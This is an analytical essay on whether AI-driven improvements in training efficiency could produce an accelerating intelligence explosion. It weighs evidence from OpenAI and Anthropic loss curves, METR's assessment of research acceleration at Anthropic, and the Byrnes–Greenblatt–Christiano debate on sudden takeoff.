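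The other problem is new techniques. Today's models understand the Transformer because they have read millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. The AI could then be worse than people at research on its own invention, even if it matches them at research on Transformers. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax".

A written explanation of the new technique wouldn't be enough, because current models learn poorly from a few examples. The lab would have to generate many varied examples or find a training method that needs fewer. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI will probably need new paradigms to learn efficiently from little data, though Tom Davidson expects these to come quickly.

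Forethought argues that such delays would slow an intelligence explosion, but it would still accelerate, because they would affect every stage about equally. If three steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each step is still half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

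That conclusion assumes the handicap will stay about the same size, which is a judgement. With r at 1.2, the middle value in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the last. If the cost of making good data rose by 12% with each doubling, the acceleration would stop. The handicap might instead shrink, since a more efficient learner needs fewer examples.

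A shortage of data seems to delay progress in AI research rather than limit how far it can go, because a laboratory can run experiments and learn from the results. But Forethought thinks the shortage could significantly delay the automation of AI research. There is plenty of code to learn from, but there are few records of researchers deciding which experiment to run. A long delay would give human researchers more time to use up the easy efficiency gains, which would strengthen the argument for a gradual takeoff.

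### Patel and Greenblatt on expert data

Patel has long doubted that AI could advance so quickly without human experts. He attributes much of the improvement since GPT-3.5 to a data industry worth tens of billions of dollars, which turns experts' judgement into examples and reinforcement learning environments (scored tasks that a model practises on). He thinks it would have been very hard to make GPT-3.5 much better at coding without such experts. He cited a report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize, a company that builds these environments.

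Greenblatt replied that AI companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel answered that oil accounts for only about 1.5% of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. This is a good answer, because an input can be essential even if little is spent on it. But it also weakens Patel's own point about Mechanize, since a high price for data doesn't show that data is the main source of progress.

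Greenblatt thinks AI would be almost as good at AI research as it is now if companies had gone without the last two doublings of expert data. In his view, training environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers know better which ones to build and because AI now does much of the building. If he is right, automated researchers could keep improving the environments without many more human experts.

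Greenblatt suggested testing this by having a capable model build two training processes, one with the best current methods and very little expert help, and the other with 2024 methods and many experts. He expects the version with current methods to do quite well. The model doing the building may already be better than anything it produces, which would complicate the test.

They also disagreed about skills far from AI research. Patel doubted that an AI trained in a data centre could run a chip factory or persuade Congress to pass a bill, because it would have no examples to learn from. Greenblatt answered that developers could train AI on a huge variety of tasks that require it to learn as it goes, and that it could then learn a new job by doing it. As an example, he said that within an hour a current model can understand the code of a large software project about as well as a person who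 has worked on it for a few weeks, though not as well as someone with two years' experience. Earlier models could understand it only about as well as a person who had worked on it for a day.

Patel's objection is stronger against AI that is superhuman at every job than against AI that is superhuman at AI research. A laboratory already has the code, experiments and results that an AI needs to learn AI research. To learn other jobs, it might need data from outside the laboratory, though Forethought calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would supply over 300 years of experience in a job. After the debate, Patel wrote that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that a speed-up of this size was plausible.

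### Complexity and coordination

AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that AI will improve itself but expects much of the effort to be wasted. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

One of Lambert's reasons is that AI agents are good at improving a single score, such as the loss on test data, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He recalls that when he was a doctoral student, people had high hopes for software that would design AI models automatically, but it never changed his job. He also estimates that gaining the last 1–3% of performance accounts for over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training.

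Greenblatt is more optimistic, partly because he thinks improvements to training can usually be combined without interfering. The MIT experiments on small Transformers support Lambert on this point, since the improvements together gave a much smaller gain than their separate gains implied. A laboratory could test thousands of ideas one at a time and still need a lot of skill, and many more experiments, to combine them.

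Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents at once. He refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that n workers can do at the same time. With 10,000 agents, a project goes just under 10 times as fast if 90% of the work can be divided among them, and 99 times as fast if 99% can be. Lambert thinks the part that can't be divided is largely human judgement. One researcher can direct three or four agents, and perhaps 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day.

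The best answer to Lambert is that he is describing AI that still needs human supervisors. AI that can do everything a human researcher does can also choose the tasks, check the results and direct other agents. His point is therefore a better reason to expect human-level AI to arrive late than to expect slow progress afterwards. The same applies to his argument that companies won't give automated researchers billions of dollars' worth of compute. If those researchers saved more compute than they used, a company would have a strong reason to give them more of it.

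Lambert also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The growth equation already allows for this, so it adds a further limit only if difficulty starts to rise faster than it has in the past.

Even without human supervisors, a million agents would have to avoid duplicating one another's work. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that the tools available for dividing and combining work always limit how many researchers can usefully work at once. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would need several rounds of changes and tests, and better tools to speed those up.

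In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how quickly such tools improve. If they keep up with the growing supply of AI researchers, an explosion happens as the standard equation predicts. If they improve more slowly than the supply of researchers grows but faster than the technology, the explosion happens later. If they only keep pace with the technology, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing lasting acceleration. In all three cases, the tools limit how fast efficiency gains are found, but any gains that a smaller team could eventually find remain available.

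AI teams have some advantages over human ones, since new copies can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and can share code and results. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving larger and larger teams of agents a fixed period to speed up NanoGPT training, to find the team size at which agents begin to repeat one another's work and to see whether better coordination tools raise it.

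## Whether AI is already speeding up efficiency research

AI companies already use their own models for much of their research, so if better AI leads to better training methods, the effect should be starting to appear. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both released records of their pretraining loss, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

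AI can speed up research without creating a self-sustaining loop. Suppose a laboratory improves its training efficiency 3x a year, and AI assistance then doubles the pace, so that two years of progress take one and efficiency improves 9x a year. If the pace then stays at 9x, progress is faster but no longer accelerating. In a self-sustaining loop, the pace would keep rising even with a fixed stock of chips, which requires returns to research (r) above 1.

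### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later stages of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers progress in predicting text the key to understanding advances in AI. He acknowledged that publishing the figures would help competitors, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

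OpenAI tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same set of internal code, which it had kept out of their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column below converts each loss into the geometric mean probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

| Model or level | Loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
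| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss record for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.80 to 0.76 would take almost two years at the earlier pace and three months at the later one. The later line covers only about nine months of models, and the ratio depends on how the lines are drawn. METR puts it between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

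The earlier line also averages a sharp fall and a long plateau. It falls by 0.022 a year from late 2022 to early 2026, or about 0.07 in total, but the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. OpenAI's models became far more capable in those years, but mostly through reasoning and other training after pretraining. So the sevenfold acceleration is measured against a period in which OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stalled.

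### More compute or better methods

OpenAI's chart shows dates but not training compute, so a lower loss could come from more compute as well as from better methods. If compute grows by the same factor every year and the method stays the same, the avoidable part of the loss shrinks by a constant fraction each year, so each year's fall should be smaller than the last. Cotra and colleagues note that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Because the loss fell faster in 2026, something must have changed, but the chart doesn't show whether it was compute, methods or both.

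It is even hard to say how much effective compute the fall represents. Suppose loss goes from 0.80 to 0.76 and the exponent α is 0.1. The answer then depends on E, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute:

| E | Avoidable loss | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 to 0.46 | 2.3x |
| 0.5 | 0.30 to 0.26 | 4.2x |
| 0.6 | 0.20 to 0.16 | 9.3x |

These values of E are invented, and the real one is hard to estimate. Even if we knew that E was 0.5, the 4.2x could come from a run about four times as large with the old method, a method about four times as efficient, or about a doubling of each.

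On a chart of loss by date, a return to larger training runs looks just like an improvement in training methods. GPT-4.5, an especially large OpenAI model from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, from 2026. OpenAI had therefore already reached that loss by training a bigger model, before going back to models with a higher loss.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Compute would explain the fall if the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the older ones, but if they lay well below it, their methods would be better. The smaller comparison runs that Davidson wants companies to publish would measure the improvement in methods more directly, by using new methods with an old compute budget.

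Even those data couldn't show whether people or AI had found the better methods. OpenAI would also have to publish how many people worked on pretraining, how much compute they had for experiments, and how much of the work AI did.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast in 2026

AI assistance is one possible explanation. It would have had to start early, because a better pretraining method affects the loss record only after someone has trained a new model with it. If that takes three to six months, any AI help with a model released in March 2026 would have come from systems available by the autumn or early winter of 2025.

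gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, gives an explanation that doesn't need AI at all. On this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining while its researchers kept finding improvements. Around March 2026 it finished a model known as Spud, which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had a proven method and far more compute than its earlier runs had used, so it could scale up quickly. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, and outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so there was enough time. The commenter doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR should have discussed it.

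Unlike AI assistance alone, this explanation accounts for both the plateau and the drop. If the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is spread evenly over the roughly three and a half years after GPT-4, it comes to about 0.04 a year, a quarter of METR's recent rate. AI could still have helped researchers finish sooner.

If the fall in loss came from a backlog, as gw argues, it should slow once OpenAI has used its stored-up research and spare compute. If AI assistance is responsible, efficiency should keep improving quickly and perhaps speed up. OpenAI expects something closer to the second outcome, judging by Pachocki's statement that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027. Loss is an imperfect test, because it falls more slowly as it approaches E even if efficiency improves at a steady rate.

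The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits that its test set is small. He also mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change.

Loss is an average per token, so longer tokens can raise it without any change in the model's skill. If the new tokeniser split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, and a better model might appear not to have improved. This could make the plateau look too flat, but it is very unlikely to have caused the steep fall two years later, unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again.

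The choice of test text could matter more. Raschka's examples of the unglamorous work that may still improve pretraining include deciding how much code to put in the training data. A model trained on a larger share of code will usually predict code better, and OpenAI's measure would count that as progress even if the model got no better at predicting anything else.

### Anthropic's curve, and the indices that didn't bend

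*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling rule at OpenAI, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their loss values can't be compared directly.

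A backlog at OpenAI can't explain a speed-up at Anthropic, so if both companies did speed up in the same year, a common cause such as AI assistance or larger clusters becomes more likely. But Anthropic, which had no plateau, had the weaker break, as one would expect if much of OpenAI's fall was catching up after its plateau.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines finished models' results on many benchmarks into a single score, shows no such break in 2026, and neither does METR's own version. In a research note on 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible reason. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long series of tokens to work through a problem. Models can write as much as they need when tested for the indices, so their scores depend on both skills, while loss measures only the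 first. OpenAI's models may have improved mostly at prediction during some periods and mostly at working through problems during others.

The note is a hypothesis, and METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its reports. It is consistent with Kaplan's experience that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ECI scores while hardly changing the loss. Together they would explain why OpenAI's reasoning training raised the indices before 2026 while loss stayed flat, and why loss fell quickly in 2026 but the indices rose no faster than before.

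This makes the fall in loss matter less for the feedback loop. Better pretraining speeds up research only if it leads to AI that is better at research, and the indices showed no matching change when the slope of the loss changed sevenfold. However, the indices may be biased towards straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do, which could hide a real acceleration.

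### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct study of whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. According to Davidson's summary, *Updates from METR report* (2026), progress at Anthropic had become roughly twice as fast, and METR guessed that AI was the main reason. Growth in training compute had not sped up.

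METR measured this progress using AECI, Anthropic's internal version of ECI, so the doubling refers to the capabilities of Anthropic's models, not to training efficiency alone. The one public hint that efficiency was important comes from a METR employee, quoted by Mowshowitz, who wrote that "one very large component" of the acceleration appeared to be gains in compute efficiency.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. This kind of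 acceleration is a reason for public concern, so it is unfortunate that the public can't check the best evidence for it.

The published part allows more than one reading. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph with several trend lines. METR had argued that the acceleration was not just a single jump when Anthropic introduced its large Mythos models. But a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits the points quite well. If the steeper slope begins ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to allow time for its help to take effect, the ratio is 1.69. Because the error bars are large, dprkay also thinks the apparent break could be noise.

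Hiring might account for some of the change. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5x to 2x a year. A third researcher quoted in the assessment favoured a factor unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

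### A delayed gain from reinforcement learning

In a thread on the same forum, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that a similar speedup had already happened at OpenAI without any help from AIs doing research. The ECI scores of the best models began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models. The change came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast.

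OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have sped up once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic a year later. If AI assistance had caused a new acceleration on top of the one in 2024, the frontier might now be moving at four times its original pace. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's speedup may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning.

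This is a serious alternative to METR's interpretation because it gives a known cause for a change of the right size, and Kaplan confirms that reinforcement learning can raise the index a great deal. METR's finding that training compute grew no faster doesn't rule it out, since a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total. A company can make this shift only once, though, and dprkay suspects that the share spent on reinforcement learning is already too high to double again.

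However, reinforcement learning barely affects pretraining loss, so it can't explain why Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026. Reinforcement learning may have caused the rise in capabilities in late 2025, and something else the later improvement in pretraining.

### Google DeepMind's experience

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer the work or contribute to it.

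A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different account. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The earlier statement deserves more weight until the company publishes newer figures, because it was based on an index and a count of code changes, while Kavukcuoglu's was a remark in an interview. The situation may have changed between the two statements, though, since Google DeepMind was releasing models very quickly that autumn.

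Naam makes a broader sceptical case using internal data from OpenAI and Google on the task horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. One extrapolation from ECI scores put the best models' horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, at 80% reliability. OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work was about 12 minutes and Google's was about 9, so the extrapolated horizon was 133 and 177 times as long. Comparing the same models on both measures still leaves 33-fold and 41-fold gaps.

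Short horizons make it unlikely that AI is running research projects by itself at either company. But AI could still be speeding up research considerably, because a researcher can give it hundreds of short tasks. By Amdahl's law, AI that did half of all research work instantly would double the pace, even if it never did more than ten minutes of work at a time. The larger gains would require AI to do the other half too. Naam's figures also include little from Anthropic, which had published less data of this kind.

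### How good AI is at finding savings

Another approach is to test AI on the research itself. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to write programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a faster way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made that code 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve is itself built on Gemini models, so AI has already made a small improvement to its own training.

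The saving was small because the code that AlphaEvolve improved takes up only about a twentieth of Gemini's training time, judging by the two percentages. Halving the total would take almost 70 further savings of 1%. AlphaEvolve also works best when a program can score each attempt quickly, so it is much better suited to speeding up code than to finding new learning methods whose benefits appear only in a long run. The automated record in the NanoGPT speedrun was similar, with a gain of under 3%.

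Choosing experiments is closer to what limits a laboratory with a fixed number of chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent carried them out each time. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

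If this carried over to a real laboratory, it would be like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments, which would weaken the argument that a shortage of compute would hold back AI researchers. However, eight tasks are few, and doing well on them is different from choosing the settings for a training run that a company can afford only once. A model might also be much better than an expert with little time to work on an unfamiliar task, but no better than a researcher who has spent years on that company's training code.

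### From a faster laboratory to a loop

Davidson divides the loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces more capable AI. He finds METR's results most informative about the first stage. Quality-adjusted AI labour at Anthropic rose much more than he would have expected from about two years' worth of progress on ECI.

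This evidence is less informative about whether AI labour can replace compute. The pace of progress doubled although training compute grew no faster, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless by itself. But compute was still growing, so the loss of methods that work only at ever larger scales wouldn't have shown up yet. Nor would a compute shortage that capped progress at several times its present pace. METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

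On the last stage, Davidson reasons that if AI didn't cause the faster progress, improvements must have been easier to find than he had thought, which also strengthens the loop. He allows an exception if hiring or compute for experiments grew faster than before. That exception is hard to dismiss because some of the researchers named hiring as a main factor. A one-time gain from reinforcement learning would also weaken his inference, since it would make research look more productive for a while without making the next improvement any easier.

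Davidson has become moderately more confident in an intelligence explosion, but thinks it "could still go either way". No company has shown that its pace keeps rising from one generation of AI to the next after accounting for growth in compute and staff. dprkay's favoured guess is that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and twice as fast only recently. That would fit the pattern, but the data are too noisy to distinguish it from a single change in pace.

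Some of the present speed-up may also depend on using more chips to run the AI researchers. dprkay estimates from a graph published by OpenAI that AI use by a researcher at the company's 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to about $7,500 a day. If that figure is based on public prices and the real cost is a tenth as much, use can double only a few more times before it becomes too expensive. A laboratory that couldn't buy more chips would have to take the computing power for its AI researchers from its experiments or training runs.

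## Whether a new learning method would arrive unoptimised

If human-level AI comes from a new learning method, that method might be inefficient at first, despite years of work on older ones. AI researchers would then have plenty of room to make it more efficient. But in *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes argues that developers will make the new method efficient before it can do anything impressive, and that a sudden takeoff will follow.

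### The case for a sudden takeoff

Byrnes believes that large language models will never become superintelligent, however much compute, data or further training developers add. He doesn't defend that belief in the post, but he argues that a better method must exist, because the brain uses one. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and in Byrnes's view it starts out almost blank and learns what it needs. Its design has to fit in a small genome. With that one design, people went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which they had needed on the African savannah. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered yet.

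Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely go unnoticed for years, which is a reason to doubt that such a valuable method exists, but he mentions exceptions such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. Cost may be another reason nobody has found the method. By one commenter's figures, a training run of 3×10^23 FLOP, roughly a human lifetime of learning, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 five years later. If researchers need many runs of that size to find the method, they have only recently been able to afford the search.

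In an early 2026 interview on the podcast Doom Debates, Byrnes said he would once have been surprised by what language models can now do. He still expected them to struggle with tasks unlike anything in their training data.

Other commenters doubted that a new design would be much better. Several alternatives to the Transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV, match it without clearly beating it, which one commenter took as a sign that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the alternatives may have the same limit because they share a general approach. Byrnes has a different learning algorithm in mind, so these results don't rule it out, but they do show that a new design can bring little benefit.

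Byrnes's next premise is that the new method will need very little compute. He guesses that it could reach human level with a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or about 2×10^22 FLOP, which is near the bottom of the range from the brain-lifetime calculation. Ten H100 chips at 40% utilisation would take about two months to do that much computation. He expects developers to use at least that many chips and to finish in a couple of weeks.

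The method would also need little human-made data. Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their abilities by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like AI would work things out for itself. He gives the example of children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and created a new sign language. A language model trained without any grammatical text wouldn't create a grammatical language.

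A system that learns without imitating people also has no natural stopping point at the limit of human knowledge. Byrnes compares the new method to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took very little more.

Byrnes therefore estimates that only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate a system that seems irrelevant from a superintelligent one. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also his upper limit on how long this would take. At the low end, a system could pass both points in the same week, during a single training run.

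Byrnes challenges people who expect a slower takeoff to name an obstacle to progress that hundreds of person-years of work wouldn't remove, but that would still let the AI do impressive things in the meantime. He can't think of one. If developers got stuck on a detail, they could consult some 100,000 papers about how the brain works.

This step depends on the quick-ceiling view that people soon get close to the best efficiency a method allows. Byrnes applies it to the training code too. Nobody would want to wait a year for a training run if a few months of engineering could greatly shorten it, so he expects developers to find the easy speedups while the method still seems unimportant.

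### More chips than the method needs

Well-optimised code can therefore make takeoff faster. Suppose two developers each have a cluster that can supply 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, and both reach human level with code they can hardly improve. The first uses an old method that needs all 10^28 FLOP, while the second uses a new method that needs only 10^24.

The first developer has to wait for more chips before it can train a much larger model. The second can immediately put 10,000 times as much compute into its next run. It could instead use the cluster to run about a million copies of its AI, if each copy needs 10^15 FLOP per second.

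If the second developer's code had been 100 times less efficient, its first human-level run would have needed 10^26 FLOP, and it would have had only 100 times the compute that run required. It would have needed another 100x efficiency gain to reach the same position. A developer that optimises its method before reaching human level doesn't need to do that research afterwards.

A fast takeoff on fixed hardware might not need much room for efficiency gains. If developers already own far more chips than the new method needs, they can scale it up without making it more efficient. Byrnes expects that the world will by then have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs at human speed. He also thinks tens of thousands of groups could train one. Takeoff could then be sudden even if the AI didn't improve its own code, though it might do that as well.

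How much a developer would gain from its spare chips depends on how much extra compute improves an AI's ability. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that ten times as much effective compute moves an AI up by about 1.2 standard deviations among the people in a profession. In the comments on Byrnes's post, he guesses that a human brain ten times larger would gain about four standard deviations of IQ. For comparison, the best person in a field of 100,000 to a million people is about 4.5 standard deviations above the median.

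| Gain from each tenfold increase | Gain from 10,000 times the compute | An AI that started at the median would reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 standard deviations | 4.8 | About the level of the best human |
| 4 standard deviations | 16 | Far beyond any human |

Spare hardware would therefore bring a large but limited jump at the lower rate and an enormous one at the higher rate. Greenblatt acknowledges that if the gain from each tenfold increase rose to between four and six standard deviations, AI could pass through the human range in months or perhaps weeks.

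The chips might also be a poor fit for the new method. One commenter argued that a brain-like network needs many long-distance connections, which current hardware handles poorly, so a GPU or two wouldn't be enough. If that multiplied the compute the method required by 100, the second developer would still have 100 times as much as it needed.

### Whether weak versions would come first

Paul Christiano thinks that developers would have used those chips earlier. In an online debate about takeoff (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he said that people can do almost any task with a lot of compute at first and with less as technology improves. On this view, a method that reaches human level with 10^24 FLOP would have had a worse version that needed 10^26 or 10^28. Someone would have paid for that version, and takeoff would have begun with it. By the time the efficient version arrived, the chips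 would already be running its predecessors.

Yudkowsky replied that the effects of earlier versions needn't be proportional to their quality. A nuclear reactor just short of a self-sustaining reaction produces little power, and the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes weren't aircraft that flew 80% slower. He said an AI system might also not work at all until someone adds one missing trick. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but said it doesn't happen at the frontier, where developers have already found the easy improvements.

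But a new method might not be at the frontier. Christiano also said that technologies are easier to improve when people have spent little money on them, and he attributed the sudden progress of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, to a large laboratory taking over from individual programmers. A brain-like method that a few researchers develop in obscurity could improve suddenly for the same reason. Christiano expected heavy investment in all the relevant technologies, but most of the money could go to language models. Despite that expectation, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

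Applying the same reasoning to Byrnes's scenario, Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone will use a less efficient version on a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research. At first the method might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime to match top experts. If its efficiency improved 3x to 10x a year, as suggested for language models, removing that inefficiency would take three to six years, but a new method might improve at a different rate. Even for language models, the estimates Epoch AI collected have error bars from about 1.1x to 300x a year.

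He also doubts that a simple idea leads quickly to a finished system. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developers needed years to get from the basic idea to today's systems. Developers could also make the new method useful sooner by training it partly on human examples or combining it with a language model. It would then start at a lower level and move through the human range more gradually.

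Byrnes replied that imitation would get in the way. If Alice doesn't understand something Bob has said, she asks what he means, and a reflex to repeat his words would make her learn less. Greenblatt answered that language models do more than repeat. Training on a wide variety of code, for instance, makes them better at many other things. He thinks the way the brain learns matters less than whether developers can find some use for human data. He seems to be right, and developers would have good reason to try, though nobody knows how much human data would help a brain-like method.

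Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's method must have been useful when it appeared. There might be 20 such parts, each hard to discover. Someone else replied that engineers developed the steam engine from simpler working machines, but a person copying a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

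Byrnes has a better reply to the argument about weak versions. He accepts that they will exist but expects few people to care, because language models will already do more. A new method wouldn't attract much attention or money until it could do something language models couldn't, and he thinks it would be almost finished by then. As language models improve, a new method has to become more capable before it attracts much attention.

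However, this reply also makes his scenario less relevant to the first human-level AI. If language models become good enough to do AI researchers' work, the old method will have reached human level first. Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison implies that language models would automate a large share of human work before a new method overtook them, and that the new method would use vast amounts of compute. This is very different from a small team surprising a world much like today's.

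Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance to an extreme version of that scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group builds powerful AI. He gives about a 10% chance to a broader possibility, that a new method or another sudden advance brings at least two years' worth of AI progress at once before AI can fully automate AI research. He equates two years of progress with perhaps 400 times as much effective compute. He thinks people working on AI safety somewhat underrate this broader possibility.

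### The Transformer as a test

Curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues imply that replacing LSTMs with Transformers made training about 77 times as efficient at 2017 levels of compute, and 352 times as efficient at 2023 levels. Byrnes can point out that this single replacement brought most of the gain, while the later components tested in the study added only about a third at small scale.

But the Transformer didn't lead to a sudden takeoff. GPT-4 came six years later. Byrnes says developers had to build huge data centres and train many experts during that time, and that a new method wouldn't face the same delays. If the clusters of 2023 had been available in 2017, developers could have gained the larger advantage without waiting for chips, but they would still have had to learn how to use them.

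That learning took years. The original Transformer could in principle handle long texts, but needed too much memory to do so efficiently. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2019 technique called multi-query attention made longer texts practical but lowered quality, and later techniques recovered most of the loss. Epoch AI traced one of these, grouped-query attention, through successive versions of Meta's Llama. FlashAttention and Chinchilla scaling arrived only in 2022.

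These delays support Greenblatt's view that a simple core can still need years of work. Byrnes argues that his method would avoid many such delays because it wouldn't depend on collections of training data and would need so little compute that researchers could test ideas much faster. If his guess about compute is wrong, this reply fails, and there would also be far less spare hardware than he expects.

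The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM could support either side. The Transformer gained more from extra compute, so its lead was smallest in small experiments. A new method with the same property might look unimpressive on a few chips, so people could easily overlook it, as Byrnes expects. But its full advantage would appear only in large runs, which favours Greenblatt's prediction that a well-equipped developer will get there first.

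Progress can also look smooth or sudden depending on the measure. In a discussion summarised by Astral Codex Ten, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued the earlier trend in predicting text from the Penn Treebank collection. The writer Gwern replied that people couldn't tell from this score when the models would become useful. A new method could stay on such a trend and still suddenly change what AI can do.

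Go offers some support for a sudden change. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best, while the total compute used in the run less than tripled. But Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range, and Greenblatt warns that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast.

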